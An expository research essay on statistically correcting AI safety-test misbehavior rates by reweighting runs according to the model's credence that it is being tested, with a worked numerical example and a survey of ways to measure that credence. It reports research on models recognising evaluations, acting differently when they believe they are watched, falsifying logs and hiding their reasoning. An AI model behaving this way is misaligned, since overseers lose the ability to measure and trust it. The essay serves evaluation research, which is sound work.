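# Reweighting evaluation results by a model's credence that it is being tested

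## Why a misbehavior rate measured in tests may need correcting

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests the model for safety. Testers set a task, often with a temptation in it, such as a warning the model could ignore or a log it could falsify. They record what the model does and repeat the test many times. The misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which the model does something it should not. Much depends on these rates. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence behind the industry's safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

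Suppose a model misbehaves in 23 of 1,000 test runs, or 2.3%, and the reasoning it wrote before acting shows that it suspected a test in most of the 1,000 runs. Its misbehavior rate with ordinary users may differ from 2.3%.

The answer depends on whether the model suspected a test in the 23 bad runs. If nearly all of them come from the minority of runs in which it suspected nothing, the model misbehaves mainly when it believes the situation is real, and 2.3% is probably too low a forecast for real use. If they come mainly from the runs in which it was suspicious, perhaps because it took the scenario for a game without victims, 2.3% is probably too high. If suspicion made no difference to the model's behavior, the figure needs no correction for this particular problem.

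Testers want to know the deployment rate, which is the share of real uses in which the model misbehaves. The obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. When the model does say so, in its reasoning or its output, researchers call this verbalized awareness.

*A framework for eval awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that a model can be unsure whether it is in an evaluation, and that even a model that is sure may not know what the evaluation is for. In *Model Organisms of Eval Awareness*, Africa (2026) sketches a way to train a model that is unusually good at spotting tests, so that researchers can study the skill, and has it report its estimated probability that a transcript comes from an evaluation. Test credence, written *c*, applies the same idea to the model's own situation. It is the probability that a model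 assigns, in a given run, to being in a test rather than in real use. A *c* of 0.9 means the model is nearly certain that it is being tested.

A model's credence *c* that it is being tested is often wrong. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that in 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations, and all nine guessed "test" more often than the data warranted. So *c* may stay above zero even when the users are real.

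Metagaming, which is easily confused with believing one is being tested, means reasoning about what grades, rewards or oversees a task rather than about the task itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI introduced this use of the word in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) and point out that it requires no belief about being in a test. A model that follows its instructions only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, and it may do so during real work with a *c* near zero. They also found that a model's statements about whether it is being tested can be unclear. Late in one phase of training, OpenAI's o3 used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably and wavered between the two, and in some scenarios the researchers had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in an alignment test at all. A single value of *c* for each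 run may therefore oversimplify what the model believes.

### Telling, believing and acting

The literature uses "evaluation awareness" for three different things, and a correction to the misbehavior rate has to keep them apart.

One meaning of evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues define it this way and measure it by showing a model a finished transcript and asking where it came from. Needham and colleagues had earlier done the same with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high score on transcripts does not establish that a model considers whether it is being tested while it works on a task. Asking may also prompt the suspicion, since some models took the control question as a sign that they were in a test.

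The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes prompted awareness (the model answers a question about a transcript) from unprompted awareness (while working, the model brings up testing without being asked). Test credence is a belief held during the task, so it belongs with unprompted awareness, though it also covers beliefs that the model never writes down.

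A model may also act on its belief that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on information that correlates with the test. By that definition, a model that is certain it is being tested but behaves exactly as it would elsewhere is not evaluation-aware.

In practice, a model that believes it is being tested does not always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, told agents outright that they were in an evaluation and saw no significant change in performance. The LessWrong author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two versions of an Anthropic model in a honeypot (a test built to tempt the model into cheating). Some runs had a line at the top of the prompt stating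 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older version presumably understood the line as well as the newer one did, yet its behavior hardly changed. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it rests on a single environment and a couple of days' work.

A correction may be worth making if a model behaves differently in runs where it suspects a test. Without that difference, a model often saying it is being tested is no reason to distrust its misbehavior rate. The ability to tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts is also not a sufficient reason by itself.

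### The error can run either way

The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, so tests understate how often it misbehaves. As evidence, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers deleted awareness of the test from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted it.

Tests can also overstate a model's misbehavior. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI wrote that testers may overestimate or underestimate misbehavior in real use if a model changes its behavior to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants. According to Li and colleagues, a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions there have no consequences. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, all six models did worse on the safety test than in comparable real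 work.

The effect of suspecting a test seems to depend heavily on the believed objective, meaning what the model thinks the test is checking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts the verbalized awareness of one open model, Qwen3-32B, by whether the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its limits. On a set of safety prompts called FORTRESS, the model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability, depending on the condition. Both groups of runs could have the same high *c*, so a tester who knows only that the model suspected a test cannot tell whether the measured misbehavior rate is too high or too low.

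### From curiosity to standing problem

The early evidence that models notice they are being tested was anecdotal. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have planted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, says the real problem began in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed awareness in 1 to 2% of cases. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo finding of up to a third for the same model in tests of scheming, so the rate depends heavily on the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's verbalized awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training that included no such tests.

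When OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 against scheming, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI noted that the model's growing ability to recognize tests might account for some of the fall. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that the internal signal of awareness of being tested grows with model size along a regular curve across 15 open models.

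In 2026 the doubts spread to whole assessments. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, recounts that Apollo saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic found awareness in Claude Mythos's internal activations in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioral audits, and noted that the model mostly did not mention it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. By the autumn, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic had acknowledged in its Risk Report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI's December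 post adds that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

### The proposed correction and its three difficulties

One response is to keep the test results and adjust them, as pollsters routinely do. When a sample contains too many pensioners, they count each pensioner for less and each young respondent for more, until the weighted sample matches the population. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed this technique, which they call importance weighting. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a standard way to estimate a model's performance on data that differ from its test data.

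Under the proposal, testers estimate *c* for every test run and how *c* will be distributed in real use. They then weight the runs so that the distribution of *c* in the test set matches the one they expect in deployment, and compute the misbehavior rate from the weighted runs. Alternatively, they stratify the runs by *c*, measure the rate in each group, and average those rates, weighting each by the group's expected share of real use. If real users will seldom arouse the model's suspicion, the minority of unsuspecting runs in the 1,000-run example will get most of the weight in the corrected estimate.

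The pollster, however, has three advantages that the tester lacks.

Nobody can observe a model's credence that it is being tested, whereas a pollster knows her respondents' ages because they told her. Li and colleagues note that what a model writes about testing gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that when a model doesn't mention being tested, that is no evidence that it is unaware. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of o3's runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

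Pollsters can weight their samples using a census, but evaluators have no record of how a new model is used before its release. They have to forecast how *c*, the model's credence that it is being tested, will be distributed in deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee when testers sample tasks in different proportions from those in deployment, but only if they know the ratio between the two and can put an upper limit on it. A company can look at traffic from its previous model, although that model may have been worse at spotting tests. OpenAI acknowledges that these conversations are private and that laboratories usually cannot share them, so outside evaluators generally lack this option.

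Finally, the pollster can often assume that the pensioners in her sample vote much like pensioners elsewhere. The tester has to make a similar assumption, that runs in which the model suspected nothing resemble real use, but they may not. *A framework for eval awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security infrastructure in a test and believes the job is real. The company then deploys it as a member of a security team, a job the test did not cover, and it reacts badly to collaboration. This difficulty may be the most serious of the three, because it would remain even if *c* were measured perfectly, and because the correction relies most on these runs.

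### What researchers have published so far

No published study appears to carry out the full correction on a real model, from an estimate of *c* in each run to a corrected deployment rate. Several carry out part of it or take a different approach. Beam's developers compare verbalized awareness in their safety tests with the level in deployment traffic, and treat a high level in the tests as a warning that a scenario looks contrived, but they don't correct the misbehavior rates. Li and colleagues apply a stratified correction to the awareness scores, which varied with the model that had produced the transcript, rather than to misbehavior rates.

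OpenAI has tried to improve test inputs through deployment simulation, in which its researchers replay the opening of real past conversations with a new model and measure what it does next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested is generally close to its level in real traffic during these replays, but varies widely among traditional tests. This reduces the need for a correction but does not eliminate it, because, as OpenAI concedes in its December post, inconsistencies in the simulated responses of software tools can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

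The nearest formal treatment is *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging changes to AI agents from logs of their past work. It shows that test evidence can establish an agent's risk only for signs of testing or oversight that occur in both tests and deployment, and it lists as an open problem how to derive bounds for agents that recognize oversight. The result covers only recorded cues in the agent's surroundings and assumes that the agent responds to no other difference between the two settings.

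## How reweighting and stratification work, and what they assume

If testers could read a model's test credence, *c*, in every run, they could plot how often the model misbehaves when it takes the situation for real, when it is undecided, and when it is nearly sure of a test. Call the resulting curve m(c), the misbehavior rate at credence *c*. The deployment rate is the average height of this curve, with each value of *c* counting as often as it occurs in real use:

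deployment rate = ∫ m(c) p_dep(c) dc

Here p_dep(c) is the distribution of *c* in deployment. The raw test rate averages the curve over p_test(c), the distribution of *c* that the test set happened to produce. The correction averages the same curve over p_dep(c) instead.

### Two ways to compute the average

Stratification computes the average group by group. Testers sort the runs into a few groups by credence. Let n_k be the number of runs in group k, y_k the number of those in which the model misbehaved, and d_k the group's share of real use. Then:

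stratified estimate = Σ d_k × (y_k / n_k)

Importance weighting keeps the runs separate and gives each one a weight:

w(c) = p_dep(c) / p_test(c)

A run counts three times if its level of credence is three times as common in deployment as in the tests, and a third of a time if it is three times as rare. With n runs in all, and Y_i equal to 1 if the model misbehaved in run i and 0 if it did not:

weighted estimate = (1/n) Σ w(c_i) × Y_i

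This recovers the deployment rate because the weight cancels the test distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p_test(c) turns ∫ m(c) p_dep(c) dc into ∫ m(c) w(c) p_test(c) dc, which is an average over the test runs that testers have.

When testers group runs by credence, reweighting and stratification give the same estimate. Group k makes up n_k/n of the test set, so each of its runs has the weight d_k × n/n_k. Adding that weight once for each of the group's y_k bad runs and dividing by n gives d_k × y_k/n_k, which is the group's term in the stratified estimate. The two estimates differ only if testers get the weights some other way, such as by fitting a smooth curve to the ratio.

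Weights of this kind come from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) covers samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. Its estimator weights each unit by one over its probability of selection, so a household with a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts as twenty households.

Such weights can change both the scores and the ranking of models. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shrank a test of money-laundering detection by keeping every illicit case and only some of the others, then used Horvitz and Thompson's weights to estimate F1 scores on the full test, where about one case in 800 is illicit. F1 combines the share of illicit cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the small set, a large version of Qwen3.5 scored highest, at 50.6%. After weighting, a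 much smaller version came first with 0.2525%, barely above the 0.2460% that a rule flagging every case would score. The paper cautions that these rankings describe its own runs and do not establish how the models rank in general.

The designers of that test knew the weights because they had chosen which cases to keep. Nobody draws safety tests at random from future deployment, so testers have to estimate the ratio. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which only a few unrepresentative recordings have labels, and uses the unlabeled ones to estimate how common each kind is in deployment. A company that hasn't released its model has no credences from deployment to use in the same way.

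Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, asked which weights an analyst should use when fitting a formula to a sample that differs from the population. If the formula has the wrong shape, the best weights in large samples are the ratio of the population's density to the sample's, but equal weights are best if the shape is right. So a tester who knew the exact form of m(c) could fit it to all the runs unweighted and average the fitted curve over p_dep(c). Testers rarely know the form, and stratification avoids the need to guess it by estimating a separate rate for each group.

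### The correction applied to 1,000 runs

Suppose the earlier model, which misbehaved in 23 of 1,000 test runs, had credences that fell into three groups. The deployment shares below are assumptions and describe users who rarely make the model suspect it is being tested.

| Test credence | Runs | Runs with misbehavior | Rate | Share of tests | Assumed share of deployment | Weight per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
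| Low | 50 | 6 | 12% | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| Middle | 250 | 10 | 4% | 25% | 8% | 0.32 |
| High | 700 | 7 | 1% | 70% | 2% | 0.029 |
| All | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 100% | 100% | |

The stratified estimate is 0.90 × 12% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.02 × 1%, or 11.1%. Reweighting gives the same result. The six bad runs in the low group count as 108, the ten in the middle group as 3.2 and the seven in the high group as 0.2, for a total of 111.4 out of 1,000.

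The corrected rate is nearly five times the raw one, and six runs supply 97% of it. How precise can it be?

Survey statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. This measure goes back to Leslie Kish. *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency*, the documentation for a piece of survey software, computes it as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that is 1,000² / 16,226, or about 62. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* gives Kish's 1965 formula, which expresses the same loss as the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance. That factor is one plus the square of the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Here it is 16.2, and 1,000 divided by 16.2 is also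 about 62.

A group with rate r_k adds d_k² × r_k(1 − r_k)/n_k to the variance of the estimate. The low group adds 0.00171 and the other two together add about 0.000001, so the standard error is 4.1 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 19%. The raw rate had a much narrower interval, 1.4% to 3.2%, but it estimates a different quantity.

Even the wider interval is only approximate, because the usual formula is unreliable when a group contains only six events. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, would put the corrected rate between about 5% and 22%. More tests of the same kind would hardly narrow this range. If the testers added 6,300 runs to the high group, the effective sample size would still be 62, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 50 runs in which the model had little suspicion that it was being tested.

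Kish's factor is a rule of thumb that can mislead here. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, point out that it assumes outcomes vary about equally in all groups and ignores the bias that the weights are meant to remove. In the example, outcomes vary about ten times as much in the low group as in the high one. Multiplying the variance of the raw rate by 16.2 would give a margin of 3.7 points, less than half the correct 8.1. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* adds that unequal weights can be efficient, as in business surveys where some industries vary far more than others. Such designs take more of their sample from the groups that vary most, but the test set in the example took the least from its most variable group.

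### Where the three assumptions enter

So far one curve, m(c), has stood for the model's behavior in both settings. To see what the correction assumes, write m_test(c) for the misbehavior rate at credence *c* in tests and m_dep(c) for the rate at the same credence in deployment. The derivation then has four lines:

1. deployment rate = ∫ m_dep(c) p_dep(c) dc
2. = ∫ m_test(c) p_dep(c) dc
3. = ∫ m_test(c) w(c) p_test(c) dc
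4. ≈ (1/n) Σ w(c_i) × Y_i

Line 1 is true by the definition of an average. Line 2 replaces the deployment curve with the test curve, which is valid only if runs with the same test credence have the same misbehavior rate in both settings (the transport assumption). Test data alone cannot confirm this assumption because they contain no information about m_dep(c).

Line 3 divides by p_test(c), so it needs overlap: every level of credence that occurs in deployment must also occur in the test set. According to Chen and colleagues, levels that occur only in the tests get a weight of zero, which wastes runs but does no other harm, while levels that occur only in deployment never enter the calculation, so the weighted average no longer equals the quantity it should estimate. This failure can be easy to miss. If the example had no low-credence runs, the weighted formula would still return an answer,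 0.34%, which is lower than the raw rate and leaves out nine tenths of deployment. One warning sign is that the average weight would be about 0.1 instead of close to 1. A tester who stratified would see the empty group at once.

Line 4 needs measured credence, because the testers must know the *c* of each run to weight it and p_dep(c) on the same scale to calculate the weights. Small errors can change the estimate a lot. If the testers misread one of the six bad low-credence runs as a high-credence run, it falls from 11.1% to 9.5%. The deployment shares matter as much. If the testers had assumed that low, middle and high credence make up 50%, 30% and 20% of deployment, the same 1,000 runs would give 7.4%. The interval of 3% to 19% does not account for either kind of error.

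This assumption also covers when testers estimate *c*. In the statistical theory behind the correction, researchers record the characteristics of each case before treatment begins, so that the treatment cannot alter them. Testers should likewise estimate *c* just before the model acts. A model that has just falsified a log might conclude that it was being tested, and its credence at the end of the run would then be partly a result of its misbehavior.

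Medical researchers make assumptions much like two of these when they apply a clinical trial's result to patients outside the trial. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of such studies, lists exchangeability (here called transport) and positivity (here called overlap) among the assumptions the methods require. Those researchers usually adjust for things like age and diagnosis, which are much easier to record than a belief.

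### Transport because belief causes behavior

Two quite different arguments support the transport assumption, and a tester should know which of them a given correction relies on.

According to one argument, the model's beliefs cause its behavior. If a situation affects the chance of misbehavior only through *c*, then m(c) is a property of the model, like a person's tolerance for risk, and stays the same in tests and deployment. Belief leads to action in this way in both mechanisms that Li and colleagues describe, in which the model behaves well for the evaluator's benefit or badly because a simulation has no consequences.

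An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require the model's belief to be accurate. If belief determines behavior, runs with equal *c* will have equal rates even when the model is very bad at telling tests from real use. Researchers can also check the argument before release by changing what a model believes while keeping the task the same.

The claim is false if taken literally, though. A model with a credence of 0.05 will not falsify a log when a user asks for a poem, but it may do so when the log is an obstacle to its goal. At best, credence determines behavior only among tasks that offer the same temptation. Even among those tasks, it may not if behavior also depends on what the model believes the objective is, as it did for Qwen3-32B on the FORTRESS prompts. Testers who rely on this argument therefore need to match the kind of task as well as the credence.

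Matching on more characteristics uses up the data quickly. Split across ten kinds of task, the 50 low-credence runs in the example come to five per kind. D'Amour and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, observe that the more characteristics an analyst adjusts for, the closer they come to predicting perfectly which group a case belongs to, at least for some cases. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents this as a tension between the two main assumptions in causal inference, since each added characteristic makes the groups look more comparable but makes overlap less plausible. Similarly, each added requirement that test runs resemble deployment makes transport easier to believe but leaves the tester fewer runs to represent real use.

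### Transport because credence balances contexts

The other argument is that *c* summarizes the context, and that test and deployment contexts with the same *c* are alike on average. This argument doesn't require belief to cause anything.

The propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) introduced in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a particular treatment. They wanted to compare treatments that doctors had not assigned at random. Patients who have surgery may be older or sicker than patients who get drugs, so comparing their results directly is unfair. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among patients with equal propensity scores, those characteristics have the same distribution in both treatment groups. If the characteristics cover everything that affects both the choice of treatment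 and the outcome, comparisons at equal scores are fair.

To apply this to tests, put test runs and real uses into one pool, in which tests make up a share q. Let x be the context of a run, meaning everything the model sees, and let s(x) be the true probability that a run with context x is a test. By Bayes' rule:

s(x) = q p_test(x) / [q p_test(x) + (1 − q) p_dep(x)]

Rearranging gives the importance weight of a context:

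p_dep(x) / p_test(x) = [(1 − s(x)) / s(x)] × [q / (1 − q)]

If half the pool is tests, the last factor is 1. A context with s = 0.05 is then 19 times as common in deployment as in tests, and a context with s = 0.9 is one-ninth as common. If only 1% of the pool is tests, a context with s = 0.01 has a weight of 1, because it is as likely to be a test as a context drawn at random from the pool.

Epidemiologists call these inverse-odds weights. *Data integration in causal inference* cites Westreich and colleagues (2017), among others, for this method. To apply a trial's result to patients outside it, the paper defines the weight as the probability of being outside the trial divided by the probability of being in it. The primer *Transporting* explains that the researcher fits a model to predict who is in the trial, then weights each participant by the inverse of the predicted odds of being in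 the trial. The weighted trial then matches the target population on the mix of characteristics used in the model.

The balancing property follows from the formula for the weight, because all contexts with the same s have the same ratio p_dep(x)/p_test(x). Suppose support questions and requests to fix code both have s = 0.05 in the half-and-half pool. Each is then 19 times as common in deployment as in tests. If the tests at that level contain two support questions for every coding request, so does deployment. The same holds for any mixture of contexts with equal s, so at each level the test runs are a fair sample of the deployment runs.

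Transport then follows because a language model's probability of misbehaving depends only on its context and sampling settings, not on whether the context came from a tester or a customer. If contexts have the same distribution in testing and deployment at each level of s, the misbehavior rate at that level must be the same too. Medical researchers have a harder problem, because a doctor may notice something about a patient that never reaches the records. The argument does require x to cover the whole run up to the model's decision. If x is only the opening prompt, and a simulated tool later returns something that a real tool would not, the contexts will differ by the time the model decides.

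Identical contexts give identical rates, but weighting on x itself doesn't work well because contexts hardly ever repeat, so overlap fails almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues give a simple case with two features. The first affects performance, and its distribution merely shifts between the two data sets. The second has no effect on performance, but its values in one data set never occur in the other. Weighting on both features gives an estimate of zero whatever the true performance is, while weighting on only the first gives the right answer. In a safety evaluation, a harmless detail that test designers habitually use, such as a file path that never occurs in real use, would have the same effect as the second feature. A single score can avoid this problem by ignoring such details, provided they are harmless.

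### Whether a model's own credence will do

Testers who use *c* are using the model's opinion in place of s(x), the true probability in the pool. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in their second theorem that another score also balances the contexts if and only if s(x) is a function of that score, meaning that s(x) could in principle be worked out from the score alone.

So *c* does not have to be calibrated. If it is a one-to-one function of s, contexts with equal *c* also have equal s, and the balancing property also holds for *c*. Suppose a model ranks contexts perfectly but overestimates the odds of a test by a factor of four. It reports 0.17 where the true probability is 0.05, 0.80 where it is 0.50, and 0.97 where it is 0.90. Grouping runs by the reported numbers still produces the same groups as the true probabilities would. Needham and colleagues found that models guess "test" too often, but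 this does not harm the correction if the error takes this form.

Putting the model's reported credences straight into the inverse-odds formula can distort the corrected rate, which is a reason to compute w(c) from the two distributions of *c* instead. In the 1,000-run example, the assumed deployment shares imply true test probabilities of about 5%, 76% and 97% for the three groups, in a pool that is half test runs and half deployment runs. If the model instead reports 30%, 60% and 90%, weights computed from those reports, scaled to average 1, give a corrected rate of 5.9%. Weights computed from each group's shares of tests and of deployment still give 11.1%, because they use the reports only to sort the runs into groups.

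Discarding information about x does more damage than miscalibration. Rosenbaum and Rubin's proof considers two contexts with the same score but different true probabilities. At that score, treatment and characteristics are not independent, and rescaling the score cannot separate the two contexts.

Suppose the low-credence group in the example consists of 40 ordinary chats, in which the model misbehaved once, and 10 long unattended jobs, in which it misbehaved five times. Suppose also that in deployment 95% of low-credence use is chat and 5% is unattended work. The misbehavior rate in low-credence deployment runs is then 0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 50%, or 4.9%, compared with 12% in the low-credence tests. The overall corrected rate should have been 4.7%, but the correction gave 11.1% because it assigned every low-credence run a weight of 18. In the half-and-half pool, a low-credence chat has a 4.5%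 probability of being a test and a low-credence unattended job has an 18% probability, so each chat should have had a weight of 21.4 and each job a weight of 4.5.

Sorting runs into groups discards information in the same way, even if the underlying credence is perfect. If the low group covers credences from 0 to 0.2, its test runs may cluster near 0.2 and its deployment runs near 0. Rosenbaum and Rubin acknowledge that some bias remains whenever the cases within a group have different scores, but their example suggests that it is often small. They divided heart patients into five groups of 303 by estimated propensity for surgery, relying on Cochran's earlier finding that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. Before the grouping, surgical and drug patients differed markedly on all 74 recorded characteristics, with a median F statistic (a measure of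 the difference) of 10.9. Within the groups, the median was 0.2, lower than expected from chance alone.

Testers could make a similar comparison as a check. Given a sample of real traffic, they could compare the test runs and real runs in each credence group by kind of task, conversation length or available tools. Large differences would show that *c* does not capture some feature that distinguishes test runs from real ones. That might not matter if the feature has no bearing on misbehavior, but the testers would know which features to investigate.

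The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes between suspicion that comes from the task and suspicion that comes from the environment, such as an implausible file system. If testers and users set the same tasks, an odd task arouses as much suspicion in deployment as in testing. In that case, task suspicion alone leaves p_dep(c) equal to p_test(c), and the weights stay at 1.

### A single condition behind both arguments

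Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, give a formula that covers both arguments. They write about treatments, but note that their results extend to differences between data sets. Applied to tests and deployment, the formula depends on how often the model misbehaves in a context and how much more common that context is in deployment than in tests. The error of the corrected rate equals minus the covariance of these two quantities among test runs with the same *c*, averaged over the test set.

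In the example with chats and unattended jobs, the covariance within the low group is −1.28, because the model misbehaves most in the jobs and the tests over-represent the jobs most within that group. The group makes up 5% of the test set, so the average is −0.064. The correction therefore overshoots by 6.4 percentage points, giving 11.1% instead of 4.7%.

A covariance is zero if either quantity is constant. If all contexts with the same *c* have the same misbehavior rate, *c* is a prognostic score. This is the case in which belief causes behavior. *Deconfounding Scores* (2021), an earlier paper on the same idea, takes the term from Hansen's 2008 work. If all contexts with the same *c* have the same deployment-to-test ratio, *c* is a balancing score. The covariance is also zero for a range of scores between these extremes, even though both quantities vary. So *c* can be neither prognostic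 nor balancing without biasing the estimate, as long as the contexts it wrongly merges are not both unusually tempting and unusually common or rare in deployment.

Prognostic and balancing scores affect overlap differently. Clivio and colleagues measure poor overlap by the average squared weight, which in the example is Kish's factor of 16.2. They prove that replacing the full context with any summary never increases this average and usually lowers it. Conversely, separating the chats from the unattended jobs would remove the bias of 6.4 points but raise the factor to 18.5 and cut the effective sample size from 62 to 54. In the mathematically simplest setting they study, prognostic scores give the best overlap within their family of valid scores and balancing scores the worst. In their simulations, a correctly specified prognostic score also performed better than the raw characteristics and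 most other scores.

Instead of using the model's credence *c*, testers with access to real traffic could train a separate classifier to tell test contexts from real ones and use its odds as weights, a standard technique that Chen and colleagues describe. This would be preferable if balance were all that mattered, since nobody would have to infer what the model believes. But a good classifier would use every file path and turn of phrase that separates the two settings, so its probabilities would cluster near 0 and 1, and a handful of runs would get almost all the weight. The argument for using *c* is that the model probably reacts only to the differences it has detected. That argument depends on belief causing behavior, even when a tester presents the correction as a matter of balance.

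The same reasoning applies to models as they get better at recognizing tests. A model that always knew whether it was being tested would have a *c* of 1 in every test and 0 in every real use. Its credence would be a perfect balancing score, but there would be no overlap between tests and real use, and the average squared weight would be infinite.

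## Measurement studies: estimating a belief that cannot be observed

The correction needs a value of *c* for every test run. Testers can ask the model for one, look for suspicion in its reasoning, or try to infer its belief from its internal activations. Researchers have tried all three methods, which sometimes give nearly opposite estimates for the same model on the same task.

### Asking the model

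The simplest method is to ask a model, as Needham and colleagues did with finished transcripts. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) reused Needham and colleagues' five questions. After each run, they asked the model that had produced it all five, counted each answer as "test" or "real", and used the share of "test" answers as the score. The method works even when testers cannot see the model's reasoning or internal computations.

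The main fault of asking a model whether it is being tested is that the question primes it. Customers seldom ask this, so the question is evidence of a test. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that several of the explanations they collected cited the question as evidence. They advise against interpreting the absolute scores and compare only groups of transcripts that received the same questions.

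Suppose asking a model whether it is being tested multiplies the odds it assigns to being in a test by 20. A credence of 0.05 during the task would then rise to 0.51, 0.5 would rise to 0.95, and 0.9 would rise to 0.99. The order stays the same, but a model that always gives its most likely answer would answer "test" in all three cases, so runs with very different levels of suspicion would all score 1.

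Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a model questioned afterwards can combine clues from the whole transcript that it had not put together while working. They add that this method relies on the model answering honestly, which testers cannot assume if they are worried about deception.

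A less leading question helps somewhat. Researchers who compared several ways of questioning models found that models classified fewer samples as tests when asked an open-ended question about what the user wanted, with no mention of evaluations. Accuracy was about the same as with the direct question. So two wordings can distinguish tests from real use about equally well but give different estimates of how often the model suspects a test, which is the quantity used in the correction.

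### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers more often look for verbalized awareness. They have a second model, called a judge, read the tested model's reasoning and flag any statement that the situation might be a test. Testers don't have to question the tested model, and it makes these statements during the run itself.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and not write that down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the AI Security Institute's tests of two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it brought up testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A tester who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was much less suspicious, even though it identified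 tests more often when asked.

The count also depends on who or what reads the reasoning. In one of their tasks, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had a judge read 84 runs of Kimi K2.6, an open model. The judge found at least a passing suspicion of a test in 21 runs, while a search of the same reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" found 10.

Changes in a model's style can also affect how often it mentions being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanied the model), the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and saw no large change in how the model reasons about tests.

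Instructions also affect how often models verbalize awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no verbalized awareness in most of the open models it surveyed. It also reports that deleting metacognitive instructions (those telling a model to reflect on its own thinking) eliminated awareness even in capable models. If a test includes such instructions and real users' prompts don't, the rates of verbalized awareness in testing and real use are hard to compare.

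### Coding models with a built-in sign of awareness

Some of the best evidence on whether models recognize a test without saying so comes from models that researchers trained to show it in their behavior. Hua and colleagues trained a model on invented documents which said that evaluators like Python type hints (optional notes that state what kind of data a variable holds) while ordinary users prefer simpler code. When that model uses more type hints than usual, it has presumably concluded that it is being evaluated.

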